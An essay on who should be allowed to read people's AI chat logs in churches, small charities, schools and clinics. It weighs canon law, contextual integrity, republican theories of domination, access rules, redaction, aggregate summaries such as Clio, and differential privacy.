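A chat with a bot isn't a sacramental confession, so canons 984 and 985 don't apply to the log. Canon 630 also covers revealing one's conscience outside confession. If a convent superior gave the sisters a sympathetic chatbot and read the logs, that could well count as inducing them to confide.

This reasoning is useful outside the Catholic Church too. A pastor who chooses the Sunday school teachers and also reads the logs can promise to ignore their contents, which is the approach of canon 984. But neither he nor the member can be sure he has kept the promise. If he drops a woman from the rota after reading about her affair, the reason may be the affair or that she is always late. Canons 630 and 985 avoid some of this difficulty by keeping the person in charge from hearing the secret, and it's much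 easier to check whether a pastor has access to the logs than whether he has ignored what he read. Someone else might read the logs instead, but a suitable reader is hard to find in a small church.

Canon law lets an ordinary parish priest hear the confessions of people he also governs, with canon 984 as the safeguard. The rules are strictest where a superior or rector controls where people live and whether they can stay. That suggests a pastor needs more distance from the logs of the staff he employs than from those of someone who attends twice a month. Canons 630 and 985 make an exception when the person confiding freely asks. By the same reasoning, a member who wants the pastor to read a conversation can show it to him.

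Other religious traditions also limit prying. A Jewish ban on reading other people's letters without permission, traditionally attributed to Rabbi Gershom of Mainz about a thousand years ago, could easily be applied to chats. The Qur'an tells believers not to spy on one another (49:12), and Islam generally discourages people from making their own sins public. By contrast, bishops in The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints both hear confessions of serious sin and can restrict a person's membership, a deliberate combination of roles that Catholic law separates.

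### The case for a pastor who knows

Many pastors would say they can't care for people they don't know. The New Testament describes church leaders as keeping watch over souls (Hebrews 13:17), and some have taken this as practical advice. In the 1650s Richard Baxter, a minister in the English town of Kidderminster, set out with an assistant to talk privately with each of the parish's 800 or so families every year. He argued in *The Reformed Pastor* that a minister has to know the state of everyone in his charge, as a doctor does his patients.

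Reading logs can look like a modern way of doing the same work. Lester can attend to only so many crises at once, and his chatbot can talk to people at eleven at night, when he's asleep. According to ABC7 San Francisco, it tells anyone who brings up suicide or abuse to call the pastor. Some won't, but if Lester reads the conversation in the morning, he can call them. A church that had promised never to look would have left them to face it alone. A member of thirty years might also be hurt to learn that the pastor could have known about her diagnosis and chose not to.

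The comparison with Baxter is limited, because his parishioners sat in the room with him, chose what to tell him and knew afterwards what he knew. When a pastor reads a log, the member may not realise what he has learned. Levenstrong would keep AI out of spiritual guidance entirely, because he thinks the help comes from being known by someone "who can be changed by knowing you". He thinks the lonely people who write at night need one another more than they need a copy of the pastor, and that members can sit with each other's grief at no cost to the church. But this would be hard for a member who can't face admitting an affair to someone sitting three chairs away.

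The argument from care is strongest for a person in danger and for a member who knows that the pastor is reading. It's a weaker reason to read everyone's conversations every morning, since most will contain no emergency. If members write less once they know the pastor is reading, as the research on confidentiality suggests some would, the pastor may know less about them than before.

This argument became public at Lakepointe Church, a megachurch in Texas, in September, when a YouTube channel cited insiders who said the church had more than 400 AI tracking cameras at its main campus. In *How much privacy should you expect at church?*, Pidcock (2026) reports that the pastor, Josh Howerton, replied that people can't complain both that churches let predators go undetected and that it's evil for churches to have extensive surveillance.

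His critics objected mainly to the cameras in most staff offices, which insiders said were there for "accountability", rather than to those in children's areas. A former worship pastor also complained that some cameras were hidden. Mehta (2026), in *A Texas megachurch’s 400 AI-powered surveillance cameras are deeply disturbing*, likewise doubts that the church uses the system only for security. A small church that reads chats should expect similar objections. If it tells members that it reads them to protect children, and an elder then brings up the woman's affair at a meeting about who should lead the choir, members will have good reason to stop believing that explanation.

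## Deciding whether anyone should read, and who

A church that reads AI chat logs to protect children shouldn't also use them to choose who leads the choir. This limit is easier to keep if the church decides why it is reading the logs before anyone opens one. Employers, schools and clinics should do the same, because the law often lets them read more than they have good reason to.

A *purpose test* can help an institution decide whether anyone should read its logs. The institution writes down, in one sentence, the problem it wants to solve. "Safety" is too vague, because almost any conversation could turn out to be about it. The institution then asks whether it could solve the problem without reading anyone's conversations, for instance by blocking something, looking at metadata, asking volunteers for a sample or relying on members to report it. If none of these would work, it decides which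 conversations somebody has to read and leaves the rest closed.

### Which problems require reading

Many employers worry that staff will paste confidential data, such as a donor's address, into a chat. Blocking software works better than reading the logs, because it can stop the address before it leaves the office, while a reader only finds it afterwards. If an address has already got out, the employer can search the logs for it and leave everything else unread.

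People who are harassed often already have the evidence. A pupil who receives a cruel fake picture of herself can show it to a teacher. The school needs the logs only if nobody admits to making the picture, and then only the suspects' chats from the days before it appeared.

A teacher who suspects cheating can ask the pupil to explain the essay or to show the chat. Metadata would be a poor substitute, since a pupil who spent two hours with the chatbot the night before a deadline could have been cheating or working hard.

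Someone has to read a chatbot's answers to find out whether they're wrong, but those answers don't have to come from members' private conversations. The institution can test the chatbot with invented questions, and members can report bad answers or volunteer some of their chats. If one answer in fifty is wrong, a random sample of a hundred answers has an 87% chance of including at least one error. Volunteers will probably leave out their most embarrassing conversations, so the invented questions should cover subjects like health and debt.

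The person who checks the chatbot usually doesn't need to know who asked what. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses AI to assess job applicants. A hiring manager judges whether the AI is suitable for each applicant, while a technician monitors its overall performance on a dashboard.

It is awkward for a boss to ask for volunteers. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) held workshops in which 23 managers and workers imagined AI copies of managers. They concluded in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* that not all workers feel able to refuse to deal with such a copy. The bookkeeper might also find it hard to be the only person who won't share her chats. Somebody other than the director could collect the chats and not tell the director who took part.

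Some medical chatbots need a reader, because checking the replies is part of the care. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) mentions two. A doctor must rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan, within 15 minutes. The team behind Therabot monitors all its replies and contacts patients if a reply is inappropriate or there is an immediate safety concern. A four-person practice couldn't check replies this way at night, so it shouldn't offer a chatbot that is safe only when a doctor monitors it.

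A lawsuit may require an institution to keep conversations and hand some of them over. The institution can keep them without anyone reading them, and a lawyer can do most of the reading that becomes necessary.

Danger to life is the hardest problem to deal with without reading conversations, because the only sign of it may be what the person typed. The chatbot can show a crisis line's number and encourage the person to call, but some people won't. Software can flag a worrying conversation, but a human then has to read at least part of it to judge whether the danger is real. This is a good reason to read the flagged conversation, but not to read everyone's.

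### The case for reading

If a school gives a 15-year-old a chatbot and stores what he types, it could learn from reading the logs that he is planning to kill himself. A teacher who found the same plan written on paper would act on it. If the school keeps the logs but decides never to read them, it is choosing not to know, and his parents would find that hard to forgive.

The usual objection, that pupils will stop confiding if they know someone is reading, doesn't by itself defeat the argument for reading. Suppose ten pupils in a year would tell the chatbot about a plan to kill themselves if nobody read the logs, and four of them would stay silent if somebody did. By reading, the school could try to help the other six, whom it otherwise wouldn't know about. The four who stay silent would be worse off only if talking to the chatbot would have helped them, for example by persuading them to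 call a crisis line. That could well happen, but nobody knows how often. The school should also consider the pupils who were never in danger but would stop asking about sex, drugs or their parents' divorce.

The argument for reading logs is stronger when the danger is to someone other than the user. If a youth volunteer asks a church's assistant how to get a child alone, the child at risk has no account and never agreed to keep the volunteer's secrets. Adults can accept some risk to their own safety in exchange for privacy, but they can't accept that risk on a child's behalf.

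Teachers also have an everyday reason to read logs, which is to see who needs help. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (Riahi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 27 American middle-school teachers who had spent about an hour building and testing their own chatbots. The teachers wanted to know who was ahead, behind or struggling, but they preferred summaries and flags, and wanted to open a pupil's history only after a flag. One said a flag would be the "go-to" instead of "having to check each individual one". Another thought parents might object to teachers "watching what my kid's doing at all times". Even these teachers, who had a better reason to read than most people do, didn't want to read everything. They hadn't yet used such a system with a class, so their preferences may change.

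### The case against reading

Someone who reads members' logs can make them less candid, as the research on confidentiality suggests, and can also retaliate against them. *What Does Success Look Like?* (Scott, Vanukuru and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of an AI assistant that helps people think about why they are holding a meeting and what could go wrong. Some of the 18 participants compared it to coaching or therapy. The researchers warn that an employer who monitored these conversations could learn about employees' doubts, conflicts and mistakes, and use them in pay negotiations and appraisals. They expect that people would then censor themselves or give insincere answers. They didn't test this, but their concern is notable because they all worked at the time for Microsoft, which sells tools for monitoring AI chats.

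Even a considerate reader can do harm. A director who reads about the bookkeeper's lump and gives her lighter work may have misunderstood how ill she is, and the bookkeeper can't correct a mistake she doesn't know about.

### Contextual integrity

A patient tells her doctor things that she wouldn't tell her employer, and she may tell her employer things that she keeps from her priest. The theory of *contextual integrity* starts from this observation. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004), the theory's first full statement, tied privacy to the norms of particular contexts, building on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of life have their own standards of justice. On this view, privacy means that information flows in a way that fits the context, not that it stays secret.

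Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the *transmission principle*. The transmission principle is the condition under which the sender passes the information to the recipient, such as consent or confidentiality. Changing any of these five elements can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

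The bookkeeper may tell the director about the lump if she needs time off for a hospital appointment. If the director reads about it in the log instead, the same person learns the same thing, but the bookkeeper no longer chooses whether and when. Her suspicion about the director over the hotel bills would also reach the wrong person, because it should go to the trustees. Nissenbaum also rejects the idea that notice and a chance to refuse are enough to make any practice respect privacy, so a signed policy wouldn't settle either case.

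A flow of information that breaks an established norm isn't always wrong. Nissenbaum would compare the new practice with the old one by asking whose interests it serves, how it affects values such as fairness and freedom of thought, and whether it furthers the context's purpose. Patients who fear that their secrets will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which puts their own health and other people's at risk. This is a reason for confidentiality even apart from the patient's wishes. The same reasoning can also justify disclosure against those wishes, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease. In a school, it supports letting a maths teacher see where a pupil got stuck on an equation, but not what the pupil wrote about his parents' divorce.

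Nissenbaum has also become more open to adding the *use* of the information to the list. This would help with logs, because a director might open them to look for a leak and then draw on them at the next appraisal.

It's unclear how closely people's reactions follow the theory. Tran and colleagues based their survey of ChatGPT users on it but detected no difference between several kinds of recipient. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which tests whether AI models can predict people's privacy choices, summarises the same survey differently, reporting that the recipient and the purpose mattered most and that consent and anonymity didn't fully make up for a sensitive combination of the two.

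In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis objects that the theory is too vague to protect the weaker side in a dispute. People can describe the same context in different ways. Supporters compare a Google search to research in a public library, but Google might prefer to call its users consumers. The theory also invokes many values, such as freedom, efficiency and security, without ranking them. Diamantis predicts that in court the richer and more persistent side would usually win, and that any practice that survived long enough would become the new norm.

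The same thing could happen in an office of fourteen people without a court being involved. The director might see the assistant as office equipment, like the photocopier, while the bookkeeper treats it more like a private notebook. The director writes the policy, so it follows the director's view. After two years under that policy, new staff will assume that every office reads the logs.

Nissenbaum accepts that established norms may simply suit the powerful, and hopes that careful analysis will expose the ones that do. This is more likely if someone other than the person who wants to read the logs does the analysis. Before the charity switches the assistant on, a trustee and two staff members could spend an hour listing who would learn what about whom. Diamantis doesn't propose a better theory and accepts that the alternatives may be worse. For a small institution, contextual integrity works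 well as a set of questions, though it won't settle every argument.

### Power that nobody uses

Even if a director promised never to open the logs and kept the promise, the political philosopher Philip Pettit would see a problem. He belongs to the *republican* tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. In this tradition, a slave with a kind master isn't free, because the slave can do as he likes only while the master allows it.

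Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines *domination* as having the power to interfere in someone's choice at will, whether or not one uses it. Interfering means removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving the person about it or threatening to do any of these. He gives the example of an employer who could fire employees for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time, so that they speak only with the employer's permission.

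Reading a log isn't interference in this sense, since the bookkeeper can still type whatever she wants. But the director already has power over her job, and can learn from the log when using that power would be useful. Roberts (2015), in *A republican account of the value of privacy*, argues that a loss of privacy can put someone under dominating power even if nobody interferes afterwards, and even if the person never learns of the loss.

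Pettit adds that people have this kind of power only if they know they have it. A priest who can open every conversation at the parish school doesn't dominate the teachers in this way until he reads the settings page and realises that he can. An institution should check who can read its logs, but checking may alert people to access they didn't know they had, so it should remove any access it doesn't need soon afterwards.

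Pettit thinks people have enough protection from one another's power if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He doesn't ask for absolute protection, which nobody can have. Laws can provide enough protection, and sometimes social pressure can too, because even powerful people dislike losing the respect of those around them. But social pressure works only if others are likely to find out about an abuse of power. Members usually can't tell when a reader has opened their chats, so giving up the access protects the bookkeeper much better than promising not to use it.

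Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit's standard of freedom is impossible to meet. He imagines a slave with three masters. Any two of them together could overpower the slave, but none could do so alone. All three are kind and have no plans to combine. Simpson argues that if one master's kindness doesn't make a slave free, the kindness of three doesn't either. But everyone lives among people who could combine against them, so by this standard nobody is free.

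Pettit replies that Simpson treats a power someone might acquire as one they already have. Strangers who could gang up on a person, but haven't thought of it, aren't a group with power over that person. This seems right about strangers, but it doesn't fully answer Simpson's worry about two people who must agree before either can open a log, because they are already a group whose job is to open logs. Pettit himself describes a team of lifeguards who would dominate the swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who could swim. So the two readers need a rule about when they may open a log, as well as each other's agreement.

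Simpson concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue. This is surely true in an office of fourteen, where somebody has to hold the password to the logs and everyone else has to trust that person not to misuse it.

### Comparing possible readers

A good reader would have little power over the member whose logs they read, know what to do with what they find, be accountable to someone else, and cost little. Hardly anyone in a small institution meets all four conditions.

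| Reader | Power over the member | Competence | Accountability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None, if nobody has access | None, so some dangers go unnoticed | Little to check | Lowest |
| The head | Highest | Knows the members, but rarely has training | Weak, as the head often checks their own work | The head's time |
| Direct supervisor or teacher | High, and felt every day | Good on work or lessons, often poor in a crisis | Fair, if the head checks | Time, more for a large class |
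| Designated person without authority over the member | Low, apart from gossip | Depends on training | Good, if the head can't overrule or punish them | Training and a few hours a year |
| Two people jointly | Depends on who they are | Better if one has training | Good, unless they are close friends | Two people's time, and delay |
| Outside body | Low | High for specialists, who don't know the members | Good, if it doesn't report only to the head | Highest, unless it volunteers |
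| Parents | Very high, and at home too | Know the child, but may be part of the problem | Almost none | Free for the institution |
| Software alone | None itself, but its alerts go to someone | Fast, but poor at jokes and context | Weak, as it can't explain itself reliably | A subscription, and time for false alarms |

Making the head of the institution the reader gives the log to the person with the most power to act on it, even though the choice is convenient and often well meant.

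A colleague without authority over the member seems a much safer reader, but that colleague also needs protection from the head of the institution. A receptionist, for example, may not feel able to refuse if the head asks what is in the logs. The institution could put in writing that the reader tells the head only what the purpose of the reading requires, and can go to a trustee or governor if the head insists on more.

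*Separation of duties* means splitting a power so that no one person can use it alone or review their own use of it. One person might ask to see a conversation, another decide, and a third check the record later. Companies do this with payments, and many small charities already require two signatures on a cheque. It works badly if the second person always agrees, so a director's husband, or a trustee who has never disagreed with the director, adds very little protection.

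An outside reader doesn't have to be expensive. Two small charities could agree to read for each other when the need arises, with a contract and whatever else data protection law requires. Each would get a reader who understands small charities and has no authority over its staff. In a small town the reader and the staff might still run into each other, so a charity some distance away would be better.

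Parents can be readers only where the institution's members are children. They know their child best and can do the most to help, but a child who asks the AI about a parent's drinking needs a different reader. A school may have to show parents a conversation if they ask for it, but it doesn't have to make them regular readers.

Even when software reads the logs, a person usually gets involved. If the software sends an alert, whoever opens it is the reader. If it acts on its own, for example by emailing a pupil's parents, nobody has checked whether the parents are the problem.

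How long a reader holds power matters, as well as who the reader is. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose rival theory Pettit discusses, thinks unequal power is less objectionable when it is brief, limited or easy to escape. Members of small institutions often can't escape it easily, so the institutions should make the reader's power as brief and limited as they can.

### The charity and the hotel bills

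None of the bookkeeper's three conversations passes the purpose test. The charity doesn't need to know about the lump until she asks for time off. Her debt matters to the charity only because she handles its money, and the charity can reduce that risk by having a second person approve payments. That would also protect it from a dishonest bookkeeper who has no debts. The hotel bills should be in the charity's accounts, where the trustees can check them without reading anyone's chats.

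Suppose the bookkeeper now tells a trustee about the bills, and the trustee asks the director for an explanation. The director doesn't know who complained, but owns the AI account and can find out in a few minutes by reading the log. It shows what the bookkeeper suspects, which bills she has and what she knows about reporting fraud. The director might read it to clear things up honestly or to prepare a false story, but either way the bookkeeper loses her anonymity before anyone has looked into her complaint.

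Making her direct supervisor the reader wouldn't help, because her supervisor is also the director. If the volunteer coordinator reads the logs, the director can ask him for her logs. Software that searches for the word "fraud" would make things worse, because it would alert the account's owner. Parents have no role in this case.

If nobody can read the logs, the bookkeeper is safe and the trustees lose little. They would miss something only if the director used the assistant to invent receipts or write the letters that went with them. If the charity can find a suitable plan, setting this up takes an afternoon, and the subscription may cost slightly more.

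Requiring the director and a trustee to agree would work for most requests, because the trustee could refuse. It fails when a complaint is about the director, who would learn of any request to read their own chats and could block it. Two trustees would do better, though each might need two hours to consider a request and would have to be reachable by phone between board meetings.

If the trustees did need someone to read the director's chats, an outside lawyer or accountant would be the best choice. Five hours at £200 an hour would cost £1,000. That is a lot for a charity of fourteen people to spend every year, but not much to spend on investigating a serious accusation against its director.

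The charity should probably have no regular reader. One trustee, who isn't a friend of the director, could take over as workspace owner. If the plan has an administrator's role that can't export chats, the director could keep that role and go on adding and removing staff. The trustee would open a conversation only for a purpose on a short written list, and only if a second trustee agreed. Nobody named in a complaint would take part in the decision, and if the complaint named one of these trustees, the outside lawyer would take that trustee's place.

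This would take a few hours to arrange and perhaps two hours a year after that. The trustee's login should use an email address that the director doesn't control, so that the director can't reset the password. The charity also has to replace the trustee promptly when they leave the board.

The trustees should take the account away from the director before there is a complaint. If they do it a week after the bookkeeper speaks to them, the director may guess what has happened and export the logs before losing access.

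### How the answer differs elsewhere

A school has a better reason than the charity to let someone read regularly, because a teacher can use chats from one lesson to teach the next. The teacher who set an exercise should be able to see the chats from it, and pupils should know this when they start. Personal conversations are different. If one shows signs of danger, it should go to a person trained in protecting children, ideally someone who doesn't mark the pupil's work or decide on punishments. In a school of sixty, that person may be the head, so the school could ask a neighbouring school for a second reader to review complaints about its own staff. A teacher shouldn't read what a pupil has written about that teacher.

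In a clinic, the best person to read a patient's chat is usually the clinician who treats them, even though prescribing gives that clinician power over the patient. The clinician is trained to understand the chat, has a professional duty to keep it confidential, and can lose their licence for breaching that duty. Patients also expect their clinician to know about their health, so it is usually appropriate for the clinician to see this information. The practice owner has less reason to read it. A complaint about the clinician should go to another clinician, from outside the practice if it has only one doctor.

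A church has fewer good candidates. The pastor may have the most experience with people in trouble, but also has power over members' roles and standing. An elder who votes on church discipline has the same problem. A retired nurse or social worker from another congregation would have more distance from the members, and the denomination's regional office may have someone trained in protecting children. Either would need to see a conversation only if it suggested that someone was in danger. A church that can't find such a person would do better to have no reader and put the phone numbers of the pastor and a crisis line on the chatbot's first screen.

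## Limiting what a reader can see

Even a carefully chosen reader can see more than they need. If the charity's trustee owns the AI account and opens one conversation about a leaked address, they can also read the few thousand others there. *Minimisation* means collecting, keeping and showing no more than a stated purpose needs. An institution can delete text early, narrow each search, or give the reader an edited transcript or a summary. Early deletion and narrow searches work in an institution of any size. Most of the more sophisticated methods hide one person among many, so they offer less protection in a small institution.

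### Storing less text

If the assistant doesn't save conversations, the director can't go back next month and read about the bookkeeper's lump, and someone who steals the password won't find any past conversations. The charity can still count how many people use the assistant.

The AI company may still keep a copy for a while, though. Members also lose their history, so the bookkeeper can't go back to last month's donor letter unless she saved it elsewhere.

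A short retention period is a compromise that limits how many conversations a reader can see. Suppose each of the fourteen staff has five conversations a week. An account that keeps them for 18 months holds about 5,500 at any time, while one that keeps them for 30 days holds about 300, so a careless export exposes about a twentieth as much. But deletion doesn't reach downloaded copies, and the law sometimes requires an institution to keep records, such as when the institution expects a lawsuit.

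The main drawback of deleting logs is lost evidence. If a pupil reveals in March that a classmate made a fake picture of her in November, a school that deletes logs after 30 days will no longer have the one it needs. That log might have proved who made the picture, or cleared a boy everyone suspected. A school may therefore have reason to keep logs longer than the charity does. It should base the period on how late such complaints usually arrive, because "just in case" could justify keeping logs indefinitely.

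### Opening one case at a time

*Access by role* gives people in a given role standing permission to read certain kinds of conversation. This keeps out colleagues who have no reason to look, but a teacher with access to her class's chats can still browse them whenever she likes. It also works badly when one person holds several roles. The head of a village school may teach the oldest class, handle child protection and manage the computers, and the combined permissions may give that person access to every conversation in the school.

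Under *access by case*, nobody can read the logs by default. To search them, someone writes a request that lists the question, the account, the dates and the search terms, and a second person approves it. Whoever runs the search passes on only the passages that answer the question and, when the case ends, deletes the rest of what they collected.

The person searching still has to read a little around each match, and a common word can match far too much. "Hotel" finds the director's suspicious bills and also somebody's honeymoon. Most tools don't enforce the limits either. An administrator who can search one account for one word can usually search every account for any word, so a written request restrains only a person who is willing to follow it. (Emergencies need a faster route with its own rules.)

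### Pseudonyms and redaction

Pseudonyms can hide a person's identity while the reader decides whether a conversation is serious. Someone other than the reader keeps the list that links codes to names. For example, the reader might open a conversation by "Person 7", see that an alarming remark was a joke, and close it without learning who made the remark. The reader asks for the name only if the conversation is serious.

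In an office of fourteen, a few ordinary facts or a familiar writing style can identify the writer. The director has read the bookkeeper's emails for years and may recognise her semicolons, or the way she apologises before asking a question. Strangers can now use AI to help identify a writer. *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) cites research on how easily AI agents that search the web can identify people from interview transcripts.

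If each person keeps the same pseudonym all year, such as "Person 7", a reader who recognises someone in one conversation can identify all of that person's other conversations. Using a new pseudonym for each conversation prevents this, but then nobody can see that the same person has written about despair five times. Pseudonyms are most useful when the reader is a stranger, such as someone from a charity in another town who doesn't know which staff have children or work part time.

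*Redaction* removes details from the text. Simple software can find phone numbers, email addresses and names on a list. An AI model can also look for descriptions that point to someone, such as "our treasurer's wife", but it misses a lot. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, told models from four families to summarise 100 invented medical conversations without identifying information. The person's disease remained in 39% to 73% of the summaries, depending on the model, and the person's gender remained in more than half with every model. The models may not have treated a disease as identifying information, since it isn't a name, but the charity's director could easily match it to a colleague who has been having hospital appointments.

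Even perfect redaction wouldn't hide who was involved in the case of the hotel bills. If the log reads "[NAME] charged two hotel stays in the school holidays", the director knows who [NAME] is, and can tell that the bookkeeper wrote it because only the bookkeeper sees the bills.

### Letting members edit what they share

Members know better than any software what they would hate a colleague to read, so an institution could let them edit a transcript before handing it over. Li and colleagues tested this kind of editing with 188 Americans. A chatbot interviewed each of them about using AI in job interviews, including whether they had hidden it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three conditions. In one, they handed in the transcript unchanged, and in another, they could change it however they liked.

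The rest could also change it freely, but an AI model first underlined details that might identify them. The model suggested replacing each one with a label such as "[NAME1]" or a vaguer phrase, such as "young adult" for "18 years old". People could ignore these suggestions. Both editing groups knew before the interview that they would be able to edit.

| Condition | People | Identifying details per message, at the end | Change made by editing | Answer quality, from 0 to 8 |
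|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 66 | 0.247 | None | 4.92 |
| Free editing | 62 | 0.259 | 2.6% more | 5.24 |
| AI-aided editing | 60 | 0.107 | 41.2% fewer | 4.95 |

Letting people edit their messages freely did little for privacy. They changed only 2–3% of messages, often to correct a typo or add something. About 19% of their edits removed identifying details, and 12% added more. With the AI's suggestions, 95% of edits removed identifying details. Yet the two groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, so an institution would learn little about whether its members are protected by asking whether they feel protected.

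The gap between 0.107 and 0.247 probably overstates what the AI's help achieved because, going by the figures, this group's messages contained fewer identifying details even before editing. The 41% reduction is a fairer measure. The researchers report no significant difference in the quality of answers. Going by their confidence intervals, free editors appear to have done slightly better, perhaps because some used the chance to finish an answer. AI-aided editing hardly changed the quality, which is the comparison that matters to an institution hoping to learn from what members share.

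People who revealed the most identifying details removed the smallest share of them. The quarter who started with the fewest had 3.5 each on average and removed 62%, while the quarter who started with the most had 13.3 each and removed 36%, leaving around eight.

The interviews were with strangers and covered a subject less sensitive than illness or debt. One typical edit changed the name of a school district to "local school district". That may keep a distant researcher from identifying the district, but a colleague would still know which one it was. Editing is also pointless if the reader can open the original. Li and colleagues collected both versions, with everyone's permission, because they had to compare them. A charity doesn't need to do that and should read only the version the member sends.

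An editable transcript works well for requests for help and for examples of good or bad answers. A member who wants to report a wrong answer can copy it into an email and leave out the rest. Members should also be able to send nothing, without explaining why. An editable transcript is useless for investigating fraud, because a fraudster would edit it.

### A course where the instructor sees only patterns

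A reader may not need a transcript if a summary would answer the question. In *From Prototype to Classroom*, Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026) describe an AI tutor they built for a quantum computing course at Old Dominion University. They hid students' conversations with the tutor from the instructor so that students could ask things they wouldn't raise in class.

The instructor could instead ask a second AI agent questions. This agent worked from totals that other software had calculated, such as when students stopped watching a video or how often their code failed. It couldn't query the database freely, and it never returned a student's transcript.

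Under this arrangement, the instructor learned, without reading anyone's questions, that several students had stopped watching the second module's lecture after about 42 minutes. The lecture moved on to combinations of quantum systems at minute 44, but the exercises covered only single systems. Students had apparently watched until they could do the exercises, then stopped. The instructor added exercises on the later material.

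But the course had five students. The paper sorts their behaviour into four types: relying mainly on videos and independent coding, leaning heavily on the tutor, becoming active late, and watching videos without writing any code. If every student fits one type, at least three of the types describe only one student each. An instructor with five students surely knows which of them has never handed in any code, so the label "passive consumer" nearly identifies that student.

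The barrier also applied only to the instructor's screen. The researchers reviewed the logged conversations and quote one student's questions in the paper, and the instructor had designed the system. Nobody tested whether the instructor could identify the students, or whether the students asked more freely because of the barrier. The arrangement would suit a course with two hundred students better, but even in a small class it gives the instructor a way to improve the lessons without reading about students' personal lives.

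### Clio and summaries of grouped conversations

Totals can show when people stop watching a video, but not what they talk about. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to identify those topics. Later systems mostly build on it or are compared with it.

First, an AI model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the person wanted, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again without private details. A model then checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private details. An analyst might learn that 4% of conversations were about planning repayments without seeing any of them.

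In Anthropic's own tests, Clio sorted 94% of nearly 20,000 invented conversations into the right category, and an audit of a run on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. Running it costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues also give a reason it wouldn't suit the charity. They treat information as private if it points to a small organisation, such as a business of 15 people. By that standard, a summary of what the charity's fourteen staff discuss is private however vaguely the model words it.

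Whoever controls the settings can also switch these protections off. For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final check, and can trace results to individual accounts. It restricts those results to a small number of authorised staff. At the charity, the person who wants the results may also control the settings.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it, each on about 250,000 conversations, without showing them any transcripts. A team at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Anthropic wants to prevent harms such as someone learning something sensitive about the members of a recognisable local congregation. It plans to raise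 the minimum group sizes substantially, which a local congregation can't do.

Annamalai and colleagues showed, on their own copy of Clio, that an outsider could sometimes learn a particular person's disease from the summaries. This happened more often when the system covered fewer conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort.

Summaries can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch when no one can read the text. A model that has to give an answer for every conversation will give one even when the conversation doesn't contain it. Asked about people's attitudes to running, it might record that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running. If a director asked such a system what each employee was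 unhappy about, it would report a grievance for every employee, including those who had none.

### Why small groups are hard to hide

Suppose the charity used a system like Clio and hid every topic that fewer than five of its fourteen staff had raised. If the staff ask chatbots for medical advice at the same rate as American adults, one in five, about three of them would do so. The chance that at least five would, which is enough for the topic to appear in the report, is about 13%. For emotional support, which one adult in ten seeks from a chatbot, the chance is about 1%. The director would mostly see routine tasks, such as writing letters and fixing spreadsheets.

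A topic that reaches the minimum can still expose staff. Five people are more than a third of the office, so if the report shows that five staff asked about anxiety, the director can suspect any given employee with some confidence. In an organisation of 2,000, five people would be one in 400.

Comparing two reports can identify someone whom neither report identifies alone. Suppose the June report shows that six current staff have asked about debt this year. The office manager then leaves, and the July report shows five. Both counts meet the minimum for reporting, but if nothing else has changed, the office manager was one of the six. The director might then mention this to the next employer who phones for a reference.

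Subtraction can also recover a hidden number. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. Even if the report leaves out the last category, a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. At the charity, a reader who knows that fourteen people used the assistant and that thirteen used it only for work can tell that one person used it for something other than work.

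### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one record. Imagine two sets of data, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains the bookkeeper's record and the other doesn't. A method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The δ (delta) is a tiny allowance that simple methods can set to zero. At ε = 1, adding or removing the bookkeeper's data can make any result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. If the director thought there was a 50% chance that she had asked about debt, a report could raise that to at most 73%.

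The usual way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise. *Laplace noise* has a probability density of (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|) at each value x, so large errors are rare. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is √2/ε. At ε = 1 that is about 1.4, regardless of how many people the count covers.

| | Office of 14 | Organisation of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People who asked about debt | 2 | 300 |
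| Typical noise at ε = 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Noise as a share of the count | 71% | 0.5% |

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this noise that produces whole numbers. A true count of two comes out as two a little under half the time, and as zero or less about one time in ten. If nobody had asked about debt, the report would still show two or more people about one time in ten. The noise also solves the problem of the departing office manager, because the difference between two noisy counts has a typical error of about two, which hides a change of one. This protects the staff but makes the report nearly useless to the director.

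The protection also weakens with each count released. If the charity publishes a count every month at ε = 1, the total ε for the year can reach 12, and e^12 is about 160,000. A director who asked for the same count twelve times could average the answers and reduce the typical error to 0.4.

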